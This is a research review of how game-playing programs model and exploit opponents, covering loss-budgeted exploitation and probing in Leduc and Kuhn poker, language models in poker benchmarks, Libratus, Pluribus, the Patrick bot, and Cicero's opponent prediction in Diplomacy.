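*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) computes the worst case of every new strategy before the program uses it. The main test was Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards and two betting rounds. The program starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and a loss budget, usually 0.15 chips a hand.

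1. **Count.** It records how often the opponent folds, calls, checks or raises in each of 12 kinds of situation. When it can't see the opponent's card, it divides the observation among the cards the opponent might hold.
2. **Confirm.** At six points in an 800-hand match, it puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It acts only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so the chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most 5% if the opponent's strategy is fixed and some simplifying assumptions hold.
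3. **Model.** It assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If equilibrium players fold 30% of the time and the interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model folds 45% of the time. Wherever the program has confirmed nothing, the model plays the equilibrium strategy.
4. **Solve.** It computes a variant of the restricted Nash response, in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision.
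5. **Check.** It searches the entire game for the opponent strategy that would do best against this response. The result, B, is the response's exploitability, which Li and Huang call its certificate.
6. **Play or discard.** If B is within the budget, the program may play the strategy and try a higher p. If not, it tries a lower one, and p = 0 takes it back to the near-equilibrium strategy.

For the strategy σ_t played in hand t, against any opponent τ, the guarantee is

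u(σ_t, τ) ≥ v − B_t ≥ v − ε_max,

where u is the program's expected payoff and ε_max is the loss budget. The opponent model appears nowhere in this formula. A bad model can lead the program to an unprofitable strategy, but it can't make that strategy lose more than the budget allows, even to an opponent who knows exactly what the program is doing. (Li and Huang add a small correction because their program knows the value of the game only approximately.)

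This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's in one respect. The program can use its budget again on every hand, so a budget of 0.15 permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. The guarantee also covers only the average result, and bad cards can make the actual result much worse.

Li and Huang compared their program with an all-or-nothing rule, which plays the equilibrium strategy until it suspects a weakness. It then probes by playing a best response to that weakness in 10% of hands. If those hands are profitable, it plays the best response in every hand. The opponents were 24 programs, 12 with one or two glaring mistakes and 12 with slight errors spread across all their decisions. Over the last fifth of each match, Li and Huang's program gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand, and the all-or-nothing rule gained 0.034. A player who knew every opponent's strategy exactly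 would have gained 1.169.

The all-or-nothing rule never switched against any of the 12 subtly flawed opponents. It kept spending money on probes, but its standard of proof was so high that they never gave it enough evidence to act. It lost money overall against three of the 24 opponents.

Li and Huang's own program confirmed weaknesses in only two of those 12 opponents within 800 hands. Confirming that someone takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, and a match provided between 40 and 155 for each kind of situation. In a separate test with a different kind of interval, the program acted against one of the 12 after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. By then the all-or-nothing rule had a higher average gain, because it switched to a best response against one opponent and earned 0.65 chips a hand. The program with a budget earned 0.20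 against the same opponent, because limiting its risk also limited its gain when the model was good.

A program that knows its opponent can sometimes gain a lot while taking little risk. Against one opponent who called far too often, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a best response. But Li and Huang gave the program an exact model of the opponent for this calculation, and against a milder opponent it could gain almost nothing within the risk limit.

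They also tried playing the equilibrium strategy in half the hands and a best response in the other half, a mixture like the one-in-ten paper strategy above. This gained 0.227 chips a hand, slightly more than their program, but its exploitability reached 2.04, more than 13 times the budget.

Li and Huang tested the guarantee against opponents that adapt. One looked for the best counter-strategy every time the program changed its play. Another pretended to have a weakness and then punished the program for exploiting it. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand to this trap, compared with 1.25 without a budget. They audited 36,000 hands across Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it and the dice game Liar's Dice, and the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the 0.005 chips they allowed for numerical error. Since the guarantee is a theorem, the audit mainly shows that the code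 implements it correctly. All the opponents were programs, so the results don't show how much this method would gain against people.

### Probing within a loss budget

Li and Huang's program learns by watching, so it can miss weaknesses in situations that seldom arise. In the larger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, but the program gained nothing from those mistakes in 800 hands because the situation that revealed them came up too rarely.

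*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) applies the loss budget to the probes too. Two opponents might each fold half the time, one with strong cards and the other with weak ones. A program that records only their bets and folds can't tell them apart, however many hands it records. Counting the hands that reach a showdown doesn't help, because none of them ended in a fold, and more data only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

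Guo's program steers play towards the situation being studied, then ensures that the hand reaches a showdown unless the opponent folds. The probability of being dealt any given cards is known, so the program can calculate by subtraction how often the opponent folded them. If an opponent should have held strong cards 500 times in that situation and showed them 400 times, the opponent folded strong cards about 100 times. Every strategy the program uses to do this must keep its worst-case loss within the budget.

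That restriction makes learning slower. Guo defines safe observation capacity as how far the program can steer play towards a given situation without exceeding its budget. The number of hands it needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (capacity × chance that the opponent gets there and doesn't fold × error²).

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many hands. If the program's usual strategy never reaches the situation, halving a small budget doubles the number of hands needed.

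In a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas Hold'em, Guo gave the program a risk budget of 0.5 chips a hand and a million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the final round. By watching only bets and folds, the program could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips a hand, and probing raised this to 0.692. In another test, the opponent's public behaviour looked exactly like equilibrium play, so the program could guarantee nothing extra by watching. By probing over 100,000 hands, it could guarantee most of the available gain. These samples are very large by human standards. The estimates also assume that the opponent never changes strategy, though the limit on losses holds even if the opponent does.

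A program with a budget for a whole session also has to decide when to spend it. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one that, before departing from its usual strategy, estimates how much it might lose now and what it could gain by saving that part of the budget for later. In Leduc hold'em, it took 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored future gains. Its budget limits how far its play may depart from the usual strategy, not how many chips it may lose, so it doesn't guarantee a maximum loss as Li and Huang's does.

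### What the guarantees leave out

With more than two players, a guaranteed minimum payoff may be useless. Jeary and Turrini suggest setting it at the worst case of the program's starting strategy, as they do for two players. But in the earlier game where three players each name another, a player can be left out whatever strategy it uses. Being left out is the worst result in the game, so a guarantee of doing no worse gives no protection.

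Games with shared gains have a similar problem. In the earlier $10 game, neither player can guarantee getting anything, because the other may demand all of it. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, presents a method for such games that balances trust in a prediction against a guaranteed minimum. In some of these games, the most a player can guarantee is less than they would get in any equilibrium. A negotiator who cares mainly about that minimum is preparing for someone who would ruin the deal out of spite, and may miss agreements that benefit both sides.

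Li and Huang's check also requires a game small enough to search in full. It took about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, where a player can face only 288 distinguishable situations across both seats. No-limit Texas Hold'em is too large, and Li and Huang leave reliable approximations for future work.

All of these budgets limit only what the program can lose. In a zero-sum game, the program's gains are the opponent's losses, and even a loss budget of zero doesn't limit how much it may take. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, an opponent's mistakes let the program risk more on further attempts to exploit them. That is part of the game when both players have chosen to play poker, but a program that used the same methods on a customer or a patient would need a separate limit on the harm it could do to them.

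## Simulated matches: how fast programs learn an opponent

A loss budget limits what a program can lose while it learns, but the match may end before the program has learned anything useful. Simulated matches are a good way to measure how long learning takes. Researchers know a programmed opponent's strategy exactly, so they can calculate the most anyone could win against it, and they can replay a match thousands of times to average out the luck of the cards. Several of these experiments use Kuhn poker, which is small enough to work through by hand.

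### Equally safe strategies that teach different amounts

Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in 1 chip and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either bets 1 more chip or checks. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet, and player 1 calls or folds after a bet. If neither player folds, the hand goes to a showdown, and the higher card wins.

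Some choices are plainly bad, such as folding a king or calling a bet with a jack. If player 2 avoids these, the only two habits worth learning are how often they call a bet with the queen and how often they bluff with the jack after a check. In equilibrium, they do each one time in three.

Player 1 has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each number γ from 0 to 1:

- bet a jack with probability γ/3;
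- check a queen, then call a bet with probability (1 + γ)/3;
- bet a king with probability γ.

All of them lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against any player 2 who avoids the plainly bad choices. But they don't all teach player 1 the same things. Player 2 has to answer a bet with the queen only when player 1 bets a jack or a king into it. Each of those two deals comes up in one hand out of six, so this happens in

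(1/6)(γ/3) + (1/6)γ = 2γ/9

of all hands. At γ = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet and never learns how the opponent's queen answers one. At γ = 1, player 1 tests this in two hands out of nine. The price is fewer tests of the other habit, bluffing with the jack, which fall from one hand in three to one in six. Choosing γ = 1 in order to learn more isn't a probing move, because it gives up nothing.

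Hoehn and colleagues compared these strategies with a true probing strategy: bet every jack, call with every queen, and bet half the kings. It tests each habit in a quarter of all hands. If player 2 calls with the queen with probability c and bluffs with the jack with probability b, it earns an average of

(1.5b − 2.5c)/6

chips per hand. Against someone who always calls and never bluffs, it loses 5/12 of a chip per hand, which is seven and a half times the equilibrium loss.

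### Fifty hands of probing

Hoehn and colleagues chose six fixed opponents, each with a different best response. Their program probed up to a certain hand while estimating the opponent's two habits. It then stopped learning and played the best response to its estimate for the rest of the match.

The table shows what the rules of the game imply for each opponent. The last column assumes that the program knows both habits perfectly after 50 hands, so it is an upper limit. Equilibrium play loses 0.056 chips a hand against each of the six opponents, or 11.1 over 200 hands.

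| Calls with queen | Bluffs with jack | Probing, per hand | Best response, per hand | 50 hands of probing, then 150 of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | +0.063 | +0.098 | +17.9 |
| 17% | 20% | −0.021 | +0.048 | +6.2 |
| 25% | 17% | −0.062 | +0.027 | +0.9 |
| 75% | 80% | −0.113 | +0.100 | +9.4 |
| 50% | 29% | −0.136 | −0.013 | −8.8 |
| 67% | 40% | −0.179 | +0.012 | −7.2 |

Against the first two opponents, probing loses less than playing the equilibrium, because they fold queens so often that betting every jack works well. Against the last opponent, probing loses more than three times as much as the equilibrium. The program can't predict the loss, because it depends on the habits that probing is meant to reveal.

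In the experiments, the program needed about 200 hands to come close to the best possible winning rate against the opponent in the second row, and several hundred against most of the others. Hoehn and colleagues concluded that a program can't expect to exploit an opponent fully in a short match, even in a game this small.

But the program can do fairly well much sooner. Switching from probing to exploiting at hand 50 gave close to the best total whether the match lasted 100, 200 or 400 hands, and it worked against all six opponents. By then the program has tested each habit only 12 or 13 times, so if an opponent shows a habit 20% of the time, the program's estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. That is often accurate enough, because the program only has to choose among six simple counter-strategies.

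The program's starting assumptions also mattered. It learned quickly when it began as though it had already seen two of the opponent's decisions, but did much worse when it began as though it had seen 20, all from a very different sort of player. Hoehn and colleagues also tried a method that chose among seven ready-made strategies according to how much each had won. After 900 hands, that method still hadn't reached the best winning rate.

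They then let the program learn while playing an equilibrium strategy. Values of γ above 0.7 worked better than lower ones against every opponent. The best result came sometimes from γ = 1 and sometimes from the probing strategy. So even in a game where probing helps, a player can sometimes do better by choosing the most informative of the safe strategies.

### What a fold hides

A fold usually gives less information than a showdown, and how much less depends on the program's card. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two types of player 2, one who calls with the queen 20% of the time and one who does so 80% of the time. The program bets a jack, and player 2 folds. Player 2 must have had the queen, because nobody folds a king, so the probability of the 20% caller rises from 50% to 80%. If the program had bet a king instead, the same fold could have come from a jack, which always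 folds, so the probability would have risen only to 60%.

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, gave the general rule. If σ is a possible strategy for the opponent, the probability of a hand that ends in a showdown is proportional to

∏ σ(action | cards, earlier betting),

which multiplies together the probabilities of everything the opponent did with the cards they turned out to hold. When a hand ends in a fold, the program has to add up this product over all the cards the opponent could have held:

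Σ_cards ∏ σ(action | cards, earlier betting).

The sum has at most two terms in Kuhn poker but can have 1,225 in Texas Hold'em, where a strategy that is very unlikely given one pair of cards may be quite likely given another.

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible strategy, and Southey and colleagues described three ways to use the result. The program can play the best response to all the strategies, weighted by probability. It can play the best response to the most likely strategy, but then it may keep making the same moves and never see how the opponent answers others. Or it can use Thompson sampling, which means picking a strategy at random, according to the probabilities, and playing the best response to it. This method explores because the program sometimes acts on a guess that is probably wrong and observes the result.

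*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) presents a program for full-sized Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In situations where the program has seen little of the opponent's play, it assumes the opponent follows the equilibrium strategy. It never uses the opponent's cards. If an equilibrium player would raise with 50% of hands and the opponent raises with only 30%, the program assumes that these are the best 30%.

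In each 3,000-hand match, the program played an approximate equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands, then a best response to its model of the opponent. It beat all seven opponents by more than the equilibrium strategy did. Three of the opponents were entrants in computer poker competitions, chosen because they had finished near the bottom. Against one of these, the program won 1.05 small bets a hand (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the early rounds), compared with 0.55 for the equilibrium strategy.

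However, its winning rate against two opponents fell for several hundred hands after it began to exploit them. The equilibrium strategy it used for the first 1,000 hands rarely made certain moves, so the program had seen little of how opponents replied to them. One of the two opponents raised at every opportunity. In hand 1,006, the program held a very weak hand but kept raising on the last round, because its model wrongly predicted that this opponent would fold weak cards, as an equilibrium player would. The opponent raised back, and the program lost a large pot. A test that risked little money in the first 1,000 hands might have prevented this, but the program had no method for finding such tests.

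Ignoring the cards can also hurt a program that faces a good opponent. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes a simple adaptive agent that models the opponent's betting but ignores the opponent's card. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card miniature from the previous section, the agent played 2,000 hands against a near-equilibrium program and earned less in the second thousand than in the first. It had computed a best response to an averaged opponent that didn't exist, and that response was exploitable.

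### When more data doesn't help

A program may never learn the right model of its opponent, even with unlimited data. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) showed this for the most successful version of Southey and colleagues' approach, which saves computing time by considering only a small sample of possible strategies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors throws rock 80% of the time, and the three strategies in the program's sample throw it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The program's model is always a blend of those three, so its estimate for rock can never exceed 50%.

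Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. He proved that its model approaches the opponent's true strategy, provided that the opponent never changes and the program keeps collecting observations that distinguish between the possible strategies. Playing a best response to the current model doesn't guarantee such observations. For example, the best response to the fourth opponent in the table above, who calls with 75% of queens and bluffs with 80% of jacks, is never to open with a bet. If a program's model wrongly matches this opponent, the program will stop betting and get no more evidence about how its actual opponent responds to bets.

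In Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, Ganzfried's method had averaged 0.573 chips per hand after 3,000 hands. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have averaged 0.576. Southey and colleagues' three methods, using samples of ten strategies, averaged between 0.537 and 0.557. Thompson sampling, the only one of these three with built-in exploration, ranked second among them.

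These winnings are several times larger than anything in the table because Ganzfried's opponents also made the plainly bad choices, such as folding kings. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent averaged 0.173 without any learning. The programs also started with accurate assumptions about how such opponents are distributed, and all of them beat that equilibrium figure from the first hand. A program facing people would lack this advantage unless it had good data on how people play.

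### Programs trained on many opponents

More recent programs learn how to adapt by practising against many opponents before the match. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to play Leduc hold'em. In the first phase of training, it learned to predict opponents' next actions. It followed the equilibrium strategy but made a random legal move 15% of the time, so that its training included opponents' responses to unusual moves. In the second phase, it learned to shift from equilibrium towards a best response, and to shift further against weaker opponents.

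Caen and colleagues then tested StratFormer against 12 new opponents. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. (The big blind, a forced bet that starts a hand, is a standard unit for poker winnings.) About two-thirds of that gain came from one opponent, a "maniac" who raised far too often. The average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the 12. Against one of these, who called slightly too often, it did 0.171 a hand worse, apparently because it bluffed even though this opponent seldom folded. Against an equilibrium player, it did 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy.

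*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the rewards its actions bring. It practised against earlier versions of itself and weak opponents written by hand. Before each decision it reads a record of all previous hands against the same opponent, including any cards revealed.

To measure how much this record helped, Murgoci and colleagues hid it from the trained program. In Leduc hold'em, winnings against opponents it hadn't met in training fell from 1.16 big blinds a hand to 0.52. In Kuhn poker, they fell from 0.10 to 0.03. The gains were spread across many opponents, unlike StratFormer's, and the program stayed close to even against an equilibrium player in Leduc.

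The two programs' results aren't directly comparable, partly because their opponents differed. Caen and colleagues' opponents departed from equilibrium play only by shifting the odds where an equilibrium player would choose at random, so they never made a mistake when one move was clearly correct. One of Murgoci and colleagues' opponents folded 95% of the time, and another always called. A program can win a great deal from players like these once it recognises them.

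Neither program works out which reply it most needs to see. StratFormer's exploratory moves were random, so they were as likely to test something the program already knew as something it didn't, and they stopped after the first phase of training. Reinforcement learning could in principle discover useful probing moves, if training gives a move credit for winnings in later hands. But Murgoci and colleagues tested how their program uses past hands, not whether it plays in ways that make those hands more informative. Hoehn and colleagues' program deliberately gave up winnings for information, but it used the same fixed strategy against everyone. Guo's program comes closer to choosing its probes, because it steers play towards a chosen situation while keeping losses within a set limit.

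### Language models at the poker table

Language models can read a record of earlier hands and reason about it without special training. There is little evidence so far on whether this helps them learn how an opponent plays, mainly because most tests weren't designed to measure it.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each of 14 language models play 5,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em against a program that approximates equilibrium play. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck. GPT-4, an older model, lost 136, more than the 65 it would have lost by always folding. These results from March 2026 show rapid progress in ordinary poker skill, but not whether the models can learn an opponent, because the models played each hand separately against a program with almost no weaknesses to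 find.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands each and let them learn by keeping notes on each other during a session. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips by a wide margin, but Grok 4 scored highest on reading opponents, with only 0.46 out of 1. This score combines how much a model varies its play between opponents with other models' ratings of its written reasoning.

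Singla and colleagues also gave three of the models notes from an earlier tournament and compared each model's results with and without the notes. With the notes, GPT-5.4's winnings were about 115 chips a session higher, while Kimi K2's were about 109 lower and Claude's about 43 lower. With only ten pairs of ten-hand sessions for each model, none of these differences was statistically significant. Twenty hands is also very little time to learn six opponents, given that Hoehn and colleagues' program needed about 50 hands to learn two habits of one opponent in a three-card game.

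A much larger tournament removed one of the main reasons to probe. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player poker and could see the full record of earlier hands. To help the models learn faster, the organisers revealed both players' cards after every hand, even after a fold. A model therefore had no reason to call a bet just to see the opponent's cards, though it could still make an unusual bet to see how the opponent responded.

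### Knowing the opponent and failing to act on it

Simpler games make it easier to see where a model goes wrong. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose at random with fixed odds. They trained a simple decoder to read each model's estimate of those odds from its internal activity, and also asked the model directly. (Researchers call this kind of decoder a "probe", a term unrelated to probing moves.)

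The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones, but the models made poor use of them. Playing the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1, the largest of the three, achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Part of the problem was a preference for whichever action was labeled "A".

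The models also became slower to learn as a game went on. Early in a game, Llama 3.1 changed its internal estimate by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later it changed the estimate too little. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to decode from Llama 3.1's internal activity than those in the middle.

A model like this would gain little from probing. If it learns that its opponent folds too much but doesn't then bluff more, it has wasted any gains it gave up to find out. The problem may be shrinking, since the gap between estimate and action largely closed in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, in games with two actions. However, the gap reappeared in games with three.

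Newer models still have habits that an opponent could exploit. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six of them at a version of matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options and one player wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. A player has to be unpredictable to do well. An opponent fitted to each model's past choices earned 26% more than its equilibrium payoff against Claude Haiku 5.5, 24% more against GPT-6 Luna and 16% more against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models could use a random number generator, the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero against the first two and fell to about 7% against Gemini. Passive observation was enough to find these habits, since the opponent needed only a record of past choices.

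Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied what happens when both sides learn. Kang's agents use a form of Thompson sampling: each guesses the other's strategy at random, picking likelier strategies more often, then plans a response to that guess. Kang proved that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a large class of endlessly repeated games, if their initial beliefs don't rule out the other's actual strategy. In tests where copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, this method sustained equilibria that depend on future rewards. A simpler method that only predicted the other player's next move generally didn't. The theorem doesn't cover games like rock-paper-scissors, and agents may take far longer to get close to equilibrium than any match with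 a person would last.

### Opponents that never change

Almost all the opponents in these poker experiments follow a fixed strategy. But one of Murgoci and colleagues' Kuhn opponents switches between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands, and Hu and colleagues tested their budgeted program under four kinds of change in the opponent. Southey and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume a fixed strategy, but did so because modelling even a fixed opponent in full-sized poker was still unsolved.

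The assumption carries a serious risk. The opponent in the second row of the table calls with only 17% of queens. The best response is to bet every jack, check every king and never call with a queen, which earns 0.048 chips a hand. If this opponent notices the bluffs and starts calling with every queen, the same strategy loses 0.367 chips a hand. Seven hands would then wipe out the profit from the previous 50. Hoehn and colleagues' program would keep using the strategy, because it stops learning once it starts to exploit.

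Programmed opponents also have the weaknesses that researchers thought to give them. Caen and colleagues generated their training and test opponents with the same method, so StratFormer's results show that it can handle new examples of familiar mistakes. People may make other kinds of mistakes. They also play far fewer hands. Hoehn and colleagues expected as few as 50 or 100 against a given person, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's program spent 1,000 hands just observing its opponent.

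Most importantly for probing, a fixed opponent doesn't change its habits in response to the program's tests. In Kuhn poker, the probing strategy bets every jack, so each call reveals another bluff. A programmed opponent keeps calling with the queen at the same rate, but a person who has seen several of those jacks has good reason to call more often. The program's estimate may then be out of date by the time it starts to use it.

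## Matches against people in poker and Diplomacy

People are a harder test than programmed opponents because they can change their habits during a match. Yet the programs that won the most famous matches against people did very little to model their individual opponents.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, played four professional specialists in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the match in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of each of them. Between equal players, luck would produce a margin that large about once in 5,000 matches.

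Libratus played an approximate equilibrium strategy. It worked out a plan for the whole game in advance by playing against itself, then computed a more detailed strategy for the later betting rounds during each hand. It never used the cards its opponents revealed. Brown and Sandholm wrote that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit its opponents, because a program that exploits someone can be exploited in return.

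Libratus did learn from the professionals in one way. Its advance plan covered only certain bet sizes, and in the early rounds it treated any other bet as a nearby size in the plan. Each night, it looked at the first-round bets that the four professionals had used most as a group, picked out sizes that the plan handled poorly, and computed proper responses. These repairs improved its play against all opponents.

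One kind of repair came closer to exploitation because it assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm call this risky and "even exploitative", and Libratus used the result only against opponents who bet that size most of the time. Libratus also made itself harder to study by shifting all its later bets in a hand up or down by a random amount of up to 8%.

A strategy like this still profits from opponents' mistakes. Libratus won 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands against the best earlier program and more than twice that against the professionals.

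Its successor, Pluribus, played at tables of six. According to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), it used a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, and it did not know who they were. In the main test, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played 5,000 hands against each of two professionals and won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

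In the main test, the professionals had a much better chance to learn than Pluribus did. Each kept the same alias for all 12 days so that the players could study each other's habits, and they could study Pluribus too. They lost even though they had "time to observe the bot's strategy and adapt to it", as Brown put it in Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*.

Brown and Sandholm left out opponent modelling because, they wrote, existing methods needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. Pluribus came closest to considering different kinds of player when it looked ahead during a hand. It allowed each player to continue with any of four strategies, which were Pluribus's standard strategy and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. It considered the same four for everyone, to keep its own play balanced.

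### Patrick, a program built to exploit people

In *Playing the Player*, Paterson and Sanders (2025) argue that the way to win against people is to attack their mistakes, and that pursuing unexploitable play is a distraction. They designed their program, Patrick, on this principle. It played six-player Texas Hold'em on a commercial website in January and February 2023, at 1¢/2¢, the lowest stakes available. They chose these stakes partly to limit the harm to opponents.

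Patrick records every action. It sorts players into types by how many hands they play and how aggressively they bet, then looks for specific habits. If a player folds to a second bet 80% of the time, for example, Patrick tends to make that bet whatever cards it holds.

Within a hand, Patrick keeps a probability for each pair of cards an opponent might hold. In one hand from the trial, it held two nines, and a third appeared among the first three shared cards. Its opponent was a loose player who could have almost anything, and Patrick calculated that 61% of the player's likely hands were nearly worthless. When the player bet, Patrick shifted its estimate towards strong hands and draws, which are hands that need another card to become strong. Patrick raised, and when the player only called, it lowered the probability of the very strongest hands. The player had a draw that failed. The response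 to the raise was informative, but raising with three nines was also a good way to build the pot, so it wasn't a probing move.

Patrick generally learns by watching. Paterson and Sanders list calling a bet out of curiosity to "see what they have" among the flawed habits of novices. So although Patrick is devoted to exploiting people, it provides no evidence about whether probing them is worthwhile.

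| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 4 professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus, one copy | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| Patrick | 7,159 players at 1¢/2¢ | 64,267 | 13.8 before fees, 3.0 after |

Patrick's opponents were far weaker than the professionals, so the table can't show which approach is better. Patrick's total profit was $47.81, including a small rebate from the website. Paterson and Sanders put the margin of error at about 2 big blinds per 100 hands but don't show how they calculated it. They also report that results within 10,000-hand stretches fluctuated by as much as 18 big blinds per 100 hands. If that was the gap between the best and worst of the six full stretches, the standard error for the whole trial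 is closer to 3. Luck could then explain Patrick's profit after fees, but its winnings before fees would still be far too large to attribute to luck.

The average opponent lost 13.0 big blinds per 100 hands after fees, and Paterson and Sanders present the gap between this and Patrick's result as a sign of Patrick's strength. But Patrick paid 10.8 big blinds per 100 hands in fees. If the other players paid about as much, most of their loss went to the website, and they lost only 2 or 3 big blinds per 100 hands to other players.

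The trial also had no control. Patrick includes a module that plays by sound general principles, and it relies mostly on this module when it has little data on an opponent. Letting the module play half the hands on its own would have shown how much exploitation added. Patrick may have won simply because it played competently against weak players. It also had few hands in which to learn about most of them. At full tables, 64,267 hands against 7,159 opponents is about 45 hands per opponent, and in many of those the opponent would have folded at once.

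Paterson and Sanders argue that the professionals who faced Libratus may have gambled more than usual because they risked none of their own money. That is a reasonable concern, although $120,000 of the players' prize money depended on their results. But Paterson and Sanders give the length of that match as 10,000 hands, when it was 120,000. They also point out that Pluribus lost chips in its main test. The 4.8 figure was adjusted with AIVAT, a method that removes part of the effect of luck. Such adjustments are useful in a short match, but with a standard error of 2.5, the main test is much weaker evidence than Libratus's 120,000 hands.

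### How Cicero predicts people and talks to them

A Diplomacy program needs to account for how people behave. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that a program trained only against itself was superhuman at two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people. It had never learned how human allies expect each other to behave. The researchers suggest that the poker program Pluribus may have avoided this problem because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

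Their own program, Cicero, developed at Meta, starts from records of human play. The team had 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of them with messages. They trained an imitation model to estimate what a person would do next, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone makes strange errors, so Cicero shifts these estimates towards moves that would benefit the player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move a is proportional to

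τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is the imitation model's probability for move a, Q(a) is the player's expected result after that move, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit.

In an invented example, England has promised to leave the Channel, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that England will keep the promise and a 20% chance that it will attack. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40% if attacking would improve England's expected score by 0.1, and to 83% if it would improve the score by 0.3. With λ at 1, an improvement of 0.1 would raise the chance only to 22%. Cicero repeats the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others are likely to do.

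Cicero deals with possible lies the same way. It gives a promise less weight when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, and it doesn't try to judge whether a particular message is deceptive.

Cicero then chooses a move that is nearly a best response to these predictions, with a slight preference (λ = 0.003) for moves that fit its conversations. If the imitation model gave Cicero an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, Cicero would attack whenever that improved its expected score by more than about 0.004.

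To write a message, Cicero gives a language model an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and the recipient. It uses the move it currently plans to make for itself and, for the recipient, the move that would help Cicero most among those the person might plausibly choose. The language model writes a message that matches the intent, such as a request for support in an attack. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position, for instance by warning a target. Cicero updates the plan after every message it sends or receives.

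Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Does Cicero ever act in order to learn?

Some of Cicero's messages look like probes. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its forces. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but demands that France also leave two territories undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast. Cicero learns a lot from England's answer, but it made the offer because peace would benefit both sides. Cicero also asks people about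 their plans, as the players in its training games did.

But Cicero's planning does not value a message or move for what the reply will reveal. Unlike the planning equation for a hidden opponent type, its estimate of the future depends only on the board. A human player might leave a supply centre lightly guarded for a turn to see whether an ally takes advantage. Cicero would count the risk to the supply centre but not the benefit of learning how the ally responds.

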